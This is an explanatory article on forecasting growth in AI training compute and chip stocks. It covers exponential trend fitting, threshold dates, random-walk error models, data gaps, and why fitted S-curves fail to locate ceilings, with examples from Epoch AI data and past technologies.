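# Forecasting the growth of AI computing power: exponential trends, bottlenecks and uncertain dates

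## What compute forecasts predict

A compute forecast estimates how much computing power, or "compute", people will use for artificial intelligence at some future date. AI developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data until its outputs improve, and to run the finished model for users. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute behind the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total rise of roughly 10,000 times. Most forecasts extend a growth rate of this kind, usually to predict the year in which a training run, a company or the whole world will pass a stated amount of compute.

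### Units, and why exponential growth looks like a straight line

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. For example, a developer might run 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 45 days contain about 3.9 million seconds, so the theoretical maximum is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the maximum, this run would use about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

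Forecasters use "training compute" to mean only the compute for the final run that produces a model, not for the experiments before it. Including those experiments can reverse a comparison between models. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the whole development of GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more.

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, from the chips and the length of the run, from the cost, or, if none of these is known, from the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch's database, reports that Epoch expects its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor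 of 31, each with 90 percent probability. Such margins would be far too wide in most fields, but they matter less here because compute grows exponentially.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number every year. That number is its growth factor, written here as 4x or 5x. If a quantity starts at C₀ and has growth factor g, then after t years it stands at

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

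Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g, the equation of a straight line with slope log g. Forecasters therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten (one order of magnitude). Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend. On an ordinary chart, the same data would stay near the bottom for years and then rise steeply.

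Forecasters also commonly express the slope in orders of magnitude per year or as a doubling time. At 5x a year, compute rises by log₁₀ 5, or 0.7, orders of magnitude each year. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln 5, which is 0.43 years or 5.2 months. At 4x a year, compute doubles every six months, and at 2.5x, every nine months.

### Four series that are easy to confuse

"AI compute" can refer to at least four quantities. They grow at different enough rates that a forecast for one based on the growth rate of another can be off by years.

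**The largest training run** is the series that most forecasts extend. Epoch AI gives its 5x growth factor a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x, which reflects only the statistical error in the past average. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known run for more than a year, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, had the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported OpenAI's statement that this was its largest training run and that it took more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) at a site in Texas. Larger runs may be missing from these records, because about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch counts as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are among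 the newest leading models.

**One company's compute stock** is the computing capacity it has available at a given time for research, training and serving users combined. Because fleets mix several types of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, up from about 103,000 two years earlier. The stock roughly quadrupled each year, while the electrical power needed to run it only tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, so the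 whole fleet was never available for a single training run.

Using compute is also different from owning it. OpenAI rents nearly all of its capacity. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million; the rest went to cloud customers and other Google products.

**The world's compute stock** is the total across all owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips take time to install, so the number running was nearer 16 million if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the stock has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that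 the computing power added to the stock by each quarter's chip sales has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while, but if sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, older chips will become a shrinking share of the total and the stock's growth will slow toward 2.5x as well. This may already be happening. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives growth in compute capacity of only 2.6x a year, as of November 2026. Growth of 2.6x to 3x during 2026 would bring the total sold to between 50 and 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

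**The largest single data center** matters because a training run is easiest to manage when all its chips are in one place. In November 2026 Epoch AI named Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known site, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI, and has nearly as much capacity as OpenAI had in total eleven months earlier. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3x a year. Growth may be slower from here. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, but the largest site would need 6 million by then to stay on the trend.

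### Calculating a threshold date

A threshold date is the date on which compute first passes a stated level. To find it, set C(t) equal to the target in the growth equation and solve for t. Dividing by the current level gives g^t = target / current, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(target / current) / ln(g)

A target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is nearly 10,000 times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 400 times Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute grows 5x a year, going from Grok 4's level to the target takes ln 400 / ln 5 = 5.99 / 1.61, or about 3.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for other growth factors, and again starting from GPT-6 Astra, which leaves a 213-fold increase.

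| Growth factor | Doubling time | From Grok 4 (July 2025) | From GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 4.6 months | 3.3 years: late 2028 | 3.0 years: about September 2029 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 3.7 years: spring 2029 | 3.3 years: start of 2030 |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 4.3 years: late 2029 | 3.9 years: mid-2030 |
| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 6.5 years: early 2032 | 5.8 years: mid-2032 |

The dates in each column vary with the growth factor. Growth of 4x, the low end of Epoch's interval, gives a date about a year later than growth of 6x, the high end. If the growth of training compute fell to 2.5x, the current rate for new chips, the date would be almost three years later than at 5x.

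The levels matter much less, because the date depends on their logarithm. Doubling the target adds one doubling time, about five months at 5x growth per year. The wide margins in the estimates are therefore tolerable. If Grok 4's true figure were three times higher or lower than the estimate, the threshold date would move by eight months, and a tenfold error would move it by 17 months.

A forecaster has to choose a starting model, and changing it from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra delays the 5x date by nine months because the compute record grew more slowly than the trend between the two. Fourteen months at 5x a year should have multiplied the record by 6.5, but it rose by a factor of 1.9. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a larger run may be missing from the database, and a true ratio of 6.5 would still be plausible if both estimates carried even Epoch's smallest margin of error.

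All of this assumes that g stays constant. Constant growth usually ends because of a bottleneck, the input whose scarcity slows growth first. A training run needs chips, electricity, buildings, data and money at the same time, and a developer with twice the electricity gains little if it cannot buy the chips to use it. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading developers use 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the chip industry delivers, whatever their budgets. Chip supply limits the world's total throughout, but it becomes the bottleneck for these two companies only when they can no longer grow by increasing their share.

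### Who needs the dates

Regulators need compute forecasts because several laws use training compute to decide which models face their strictest rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can calculate the compute of a planned run from the chips and the schedule. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and most universities and small companies fall outside the rules because they can't afford runs of this size.

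Training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so a model can stay below the threshold and still have the abilities that worried the legislators. Outsiders also have trouble checking which models exceed the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or over 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were under but could not confidently rule out.

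A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. At 5x a year, the largest run goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 17 months, less time than most legislatures take to pass a law. Actual growth was close to that pace. OpenAI released GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, and xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, in February 2025. A threshold that covers a few exceptional models when lawmakers draft it can cover dozens by the time the rules apply, so Epoch AI has also projected the number of models above various thresholds through 2030.

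Companies that build power plants, chip factories and data centers have to commit to new capacity well before they can use it. Epoch AI puts this lead time at about two years for a data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over 2.1 years, growth of 5x a year multiplies a quantity by 29, while growth of 2.5x a year multiplies it by 7. A company that plans for the faster rate will have expensive capacity standing idle if growth follows the slower one, and planning for the slower rate when growth is faster creates a shortage that takes another two years to fix.

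Forecasters of AI capability use compute forecasts as an input. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the world's compute stock will grow about 2.25x a year, or tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. It then divides this total among the leading companies to estimate what each could train and run. If the stock reaches 100 million a year late, the steps of the scenario that depend on that much compute will happen later too.

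## Fitting a trend line and projecting it forward

The growth factors behind these threshold dates are estimates from past data, and most forecasters obtain them by log-linear regression. They choose a series, such as training compute, and decide which models belong in it. They take the logarithm of each model's compute, y, and plot it against the release date, t. They then fit a straight line, y = a + bt, by least squares, choosing a and b to make the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. The slope is

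b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and the logarithms. With natural logarithms, the growth factor is g = e^b. Extending the line to a later date gives the forecast.

The choices made before fitting a trend line, and the assumption about how the data scatter around it, can shift the forecast date by years.

### Which models count

In 2024 Epoch AI fitted lines to many subsets of its database, using data up to May of that year. "Notable" models are highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used. A model belongs to the running top 10 if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The last column of the table applies each growth factor to the 213-fold increase from GPT-6 Astra to 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

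| Models included | Period | Growth factor (90% interval) | Years from GPT-6 Astra to 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 3.8 |
| Running top 10 | 2010–2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 3.2 |
| Running top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 3.7 |
| Running top 10, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.5 |
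| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models only | five models | 10.9x (4.0x to 62.6x) | 2.2 |

The same database therefore gives dates from late 2028 to early 2031. Some of the spread arises because language models began small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, so their 9.5x growth includes a catch-up that cannot happen twice. Epoch AI put growth among the top ten language models after that point at 5.0x. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, used most of their training compute to simulate games. Whether to count them is a matter of judgment, and these two points alone move the estimate from 4.2x to 3.3x.

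Other choices matter less. With any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, the annual growth factor since 2010 stays between 5.15x and 5.44x. The estimate for all notable models has also been stable over time. Epoch AI found 4.4x a year in 2022 and 4.1x in 2024, after tripling its number of compute estimates, and Our World in Data gave 4.3x in December 2026. But a 16-year average over some 550 models changes slowly whatever the largest developers do next. When Epoch AI used only the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it got a similar central figure, 4.4x, but with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Over four years, compute would grow 5-fold at the low end of that interval and 19,000-fold at the high end.

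All these definitions rank models by compute. Ranking them by performance shows much slower growth, because the largest models are not always the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6x a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about 5x a year.

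The unit matters in the same way for chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6× in a year, while the chips' total 8-bit operations per second grew 2.6×.

### Whether shocks fade or accumulate

Epoch AI tested its growth factors by starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and growth of 5x gives 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, was trained with about 2 × 10^25. This test is a little generous because the growth factors were estimated partly from the models they were meant to predict. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the top 10. These rates give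 about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 falls between the two projections, but they differ by almost a factor of nine after less than three years.

The largest known training runs have recently fallen below the same lines. In February 2025 Grok-3 was still between the 4x and 5x lines. By September 2026 the lines had reached 1.8 × 10^27 and 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP, but GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, had used only 9.4 × 10^26. A forecaster has to decide whether the next record will return to the old line or growth will continue from the lower level. At 5x a year, the line from GPT-3 reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in autumn 2028, while growth from GPT-6 Astra reaches it at the start of 2030.

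Each answer corresponds to a statistical model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out both for the cost of technologies, and the same equations apply to the logarithm of compute. In the first, the data scatter independently around a fixed line:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Here μ is the yearly trend and e_t is a random deviation that affects only year t, so a forecaster can't use a bad year to predict the next one. The intervals that come with a fitted line are usually based on this assumption.

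The second model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Each year starts from where the previous year ended, so a shock n_t stays in the series permanently. If a delayed power plant holds back compute in one year, all later years start from a lower base. The best estimate of μ is now the average yearly change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the points in between cancel out. From GPT-3 to Grok-3 this gives growth of 4.7x a year, but from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra it gives 3.6x, which would put 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2030.

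The random walk also gives a simple formula for the forecast error. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes and τ the number of years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so τ years add τK².
- **A wrong trend.** The estimate of μ is an average of m changes and has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

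Future shocks and uncertainty about the trend together give the forecast error a variance of K²(τ + τ²/m). When the horizon τ is shorter than the historical record m, the shocks contribute more than the uncertain trend does, and more past data can't reduce their contribution.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval gives a range for an estimated quantity, such as the average growth factor over the past ten years. A prediction interval gives a range for a future observation, so it must also account for future shocks. Published growth factors almost always come with confidence intervals, which readers can easily mistake for prediction intervals.

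Suppose compute has grown 4.5x a year over ten yearly changes, with K = 0.5. A typical shock then multiplies or divides a year's growth by e^0.5, or 1.65, so years of 2.7x and 7.4x would be common. For a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (5 + 25/10) = 1.875 and the standard deviation is 1.37. The 90 percent prediction interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 2.25, each way. The central forecast is growth of about 1,850-fold. Dividing and multiplying it by e^2.25, or about 9.5, gives an interval from roughly 190-fold to 17,500-fold. Dividing 2.25 by ln 4.5 converts that margin into time, about 1.5 years each way.

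The table compares this with a straight line fitted to data with the same year-to-year volatility. The last row allows for shocks that tend to persist, which the next part discusses.

| Statistical model | 90% confidence interval for the growth factor | 90% prediction interval, five years ahead | In time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with independent errors | 4.3x to 4.8x | factor of 2.3 each way | about 0.5 years each way |
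| Random walk with drift | 3.5x to 5.8x | factor of 9.5 each way | 1.5 years each way |
| Random walk with persistent shocks | 3.2x to 6.4x | factor of 19 each way | 1.9 years each way |

Even these figures assume that the forecaster knows K exactly, but ten observations give only an uncertain estimate of it. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution, which gives large errors more probability than the normal distribution does. For the plain random walk, this widens the interval to a factor of 12, or 1.7 years each way.

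Epoch AI used the bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals for the growth rate of training compute. It repeatedly drew random samples from its list of models, refitted the line and recorded how much the slope varied. This method treats the models as independent, but many came from the same few companies and ran on the same generation of chips. A shortage or a wave of investment can move a whole group of points together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, even for the past average growth rate.

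### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked the random walk against historical costs. They collected data on 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology they went back to a past year, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, looking up to 20 years ahead.

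The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond modelled this persistence with a parameter θ, which carries part of each year's shock over into the next. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well, and the last row of the table above uses it. Direct estimates from the individual cost series averaged only about 0.25, so the higher value may also be compensating for other faults in the model.

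The random walk model gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods. Using more years of past data improved the forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest window tested in detail. Most of the cost records are too short to show directly that shocks are permanent, so the case for the random walk rests mainly on these forecasting results.

Farmer and Lafond's results are a useful guide to AI compute, but probably an optimistic one. They excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies those would be. Their data also cover unit costs, whereas training compute depends on both chip prices and how much companies spend, and budgets can change faster than manufacturing costs.

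The fastest-improving technologies were also the most volatile. For something that grows 4.5x a year, the paper's two fitted curves imply K of about 0.7 and 1.2. Both figures are extrapolations, because nothing in the data improved that fast, but they suggest that the example's 0.5 is not too high. With K = 0.7 and independent shocks, the interval for a five-year forecast is about two years each way.

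### What a different window does to the chip forecast

Epoch AI's two 2026 estimates for AI chips show how much the starting year affects a trend line's growth rate. In January, it fitted a line to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October, it reported growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Over four years, 3.3x a year multiplies the computing power sold each quarter by 119, while 2.5x a year multiplies it by 39. At the slower rate, it would take 5.2 years to grow 119-fold.

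The October figure is below the January interval, but both calculations could be correct. The January interval came from the standard error of the slope, so it measures the uncertainty in the average growth factor since 2022, assuming that growth was constant throughout. Growth does not look constant in the quarterly data. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 and 77,000 in the fourth. Total sales then rose almost sixfold in the year to the fourth quarter of 2023, as ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100. A trend line starting in 2022 therefore averages a flat period, a surge and the slower growth that followed.

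The surge appears to continue into 2024 partly because Epoch AI's data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in the first quarter of that year. These makers account for about 232,000 of the 925,000 H100-equivalents recorded in that quarter and none of the 534,000 in the quarter before. Epoch AI judged the effect on the growth rate to be minimal, but if the three makers had held a similar share of sales in 2022 and 2023, the growth factor since 2022 would be nearer 3x. The 2024 window avoids this problem.

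A longer window does not raise the estimate. Counting Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI found that total computing power had grown 2.3x a year since 2019. For a forecast from late 2026, 2.5x is the better central figure, because a return to 3.3x would require something like another 2023. The 2.5x figure still rests on only about ten quarters of data. Those quarters showed signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found these statistically insignificant and thought they might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. A few days later, a report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* showed that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips had doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. When growth is this uneven, each new quarter can change the fitted rate.

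### Errors in the data

Random errors in individual compute estimates matter little when there are many models, because they mostly cancel. Errors at the end of the series matter more. The points furthest from the average date have the most influence on a regression line's slope, and a random-walk forecast starts from the last point. In the 4.5x example, if the last of 11 yearly values is too low by a factor of 3, the five-year forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8 with a fitted line and 5.2 with a random walk.

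Many of the missing compute figures are for the newest models. The seven highest estimates in Epoch AI's database are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None are for Anthropic's models, although Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A fitted line may therefore show a slowdown at the top that is partly due to missing data.

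When a developer reveals too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate it from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, and the estimate for one model, DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while they answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. Its mid-2025 list of very large models therefore had no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

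Estimates can also change long after a model comes out. The same list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of its figure for Grok 4. By September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million. Unless OpenAI paid far more per operation than xAI, that implies GPT-4.5 used several times as much compute as the list estimated.

Chip sales are easier to track because public companies report revenue, but some of the numbers are still guesses. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* relies mainly on two rough figures: the number of Trainium2 chips in two data centers built for Anthropic (about 1.3 million in January 2026) and their share of all those in use (perhaps half). If the true share were 40 percent, the total would be 3.3 million chips instead of 2.6 million. For Huawei, Epoch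 AI enters the same round number of chips for several quarters in a row and warns readers not to take the intervals "too literally".

### GPT-5 and the changing meaning of a training run

For years, each new GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer. Extending the 10.9x annual growth of the flagship GPT models to GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have given a higher forecast, about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

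Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) traces this to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine its behavior, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods made post-training so much more productive that, Epoch AI estimates, a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, spending $2 million on post-training with the new methods and $20 million on pre-training matches the performance that previously took $2 million and $200 million.

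OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more specially prepared tasks and more time, and rivals were already ahead in coding. It chose a smaller model that it could improve quickly. Its projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a forecaster who followed only final training runs would have seen a decline while OpenAI's total research compute was growing.

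Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further growth would then require larger training runs overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra did use more. Its 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP was about the level that the old pattern had implied for GPT-5, but it came 13 months later than the pattern implied.

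The definition of a training run is unsettled. When developers use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it would move some models that now look small to near the top of the chart and change the fitted line.

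## Why past growth does not show where it will stop

Extending a straight trend line assumes that growth never slows. Compute can't grow 5x a year forever, because it would soon need more money and electricity than the world has. Fitting a curve that levels off rarely shows where growth will stop, because data from a period of fast growth contain almost no information about the ceiling.

### The logistic curve

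The standard curve for growth that levels off is the logistic curve, which solves the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/L)

Here x is the growing quantity, L is its ceiling and r is its initial growth rate, which is ln 4, or 1.39, for fourfold annual growth. When x is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As x approaches L, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops. At any moment x is growing by a factor of e^(r(1 − x/L)) per year, which here equals 4^(1 − x/L).

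| Share of the ceiling reached | Current growth factor | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.99x | 5.0 years |
| 1% | 3.94x | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 3.5x | 1.6 years |
| 25% | 2.8x | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.0x | – |

The times follow from the logistic curve, on which the ratio x/(L − x) multiplies by exactly 4 every year. The ratio is 1/9 at 10 percent of the ceiling and 1 at 50 percent, so growing from 10 to 50 percent takes ln 9 / ln 4, or 1.6 years. Growing from 50 to 90 percent takes another 1.6 years, and by then the series grows only 1.15x a year. At 10 percent, a forecaster would see little sign of this slowdown, because the series still grows 3.5x a year. If a typical shock multiplies or divides a year's growth by 1.65, as in the earlier example, a year of 3.5x looks normal for a 4x trend.

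Suppose two logistic curves start with growth of 4x per year and pass through GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, but one has a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP and the other 10^30. Before that date, the curves are always within about 10 percent of each other, much less than the factor of 3 by which even Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates can be off. By September 2030, the first curve has reached 9.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the second 1.9 × 10^29, a 20-fold difference.

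With perfect measurements, a forecaster could in principle work out L, because a logistic curve starts slowing slightly from the beginning. Real growth may not slow so early. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues constructed S-shaped curves that grow exponentially up to half their ceiling and then slow down. Below that point, curves with different ceilings can be identical, so even infinitely many exact measurements could not tell them apart. AI compute could easily behave this way. The two developers in the earlier example quadruple their stock every year by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and their past growth does not show that they are running out of share to take.

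### How far off fitted ceilings are

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) measured how much of an S-curve a forecaster needs to estimate its ceiling. They ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the amount of random noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

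Compute data meet neither condition. The estimates have errors far larger than 10 percent. A 4x trend has already slowed to 2x by the halfway point of its curve, so the method becomes reliable only once the slowdown is obvious. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, which real data may not follow.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate from less of the curve. In *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, Debecker and Modis (2020) re-examined the simulated fits that used only the first 20 percent of a curve. In these fits, a growth rate r 10 percent lower could go with a ceiling up to twice as high. Lowering r by 10 percent turns a 4x trend into a 3.5x trend. Epoch AI's interval for the largest training runs, 4x to 6x, spans a difference of more than 20 percent in r.

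Fitted S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low and too early. Modis (2007) warned of this bias in fitting programs in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, drawing on more than 15,000 fits to historical data. To compensate, Modis usually made several fits with different weights on the data points and kept the one with the highest ceiling. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates made this way was still 18 percent too low ten years later.

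Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias in the date of the turning point, where absolute growth stops accelerating. They simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived. Until the real turning point, the fitted one kept moving later and stayed close to the date of the latest data. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the turning point as a lower bound. If there is reason to think growth slows sharply while the curve is still near zero, they would treat the ceiling as an upper bound instead.

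### The epidemic whose peak could not be forecast

Epidemiologists face the same problem, even though they have daily data and a good understanding of why epidemics slow down. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain. They used a standard epidemic model, which tracks how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, and added a group of susceptible people confined by lockdown. They fitted it to the number of active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, using a Bayesian method that assigns a probability to each combination of parameters consistent with the data, rather than keeping only the best-fitting one.

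The model matched the past well but gave contradictory forecasts. In 26 percent of the forecasts the lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak, and in the other 74 percent it only slowed the growth. The actual peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak does not show that the odds were wrong. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the model's range for the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was about three months wide.

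Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues replaced the Spanish records with error-free data generated by the model itself, the growth phase was still compatible with widely different futures. A visible slowdown did not show which future to expect either, because the curve of cases bent downward both in forecasts that led to a peak and in those that led to slower exponential growth. The low compute figure for GPT-6 Astra is ambiguous in the same way. Training compute could be approaching a ceiling, or it could keep growing for another decade at a lower rate, such as 3x a year.

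### Slowdowns that did not come

Forecasters who know that exponential growth must end often predict the end too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues plotted the many later forecasts of an imminent peak and found that production had kept rising throughout. The forecasters were right that oil production has a limit, because oil is finite, but they could infer little from that about when it would peak. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the same mistake in the World Energy Outlook, an annual report that repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off.

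METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". In a recent case, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* The fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The S-curve's squared error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential curve, but the comparison favors the S-curve because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons.

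At about the same time, *METR Time Horizons* interpreted METR's measurements in the opposite way. Time horizons had doubled every seven months in the original trend but about every 3.5 months since 2024, although the post expected the faster pace to be temporary. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released did not follow the flattening curve. Ge and colleagues had offered their fit as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile, and had said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. But their fit put the turning point shortly before the end of the data, where the bias in such fits tends to put it, so it was weak evidence of a slowdown.

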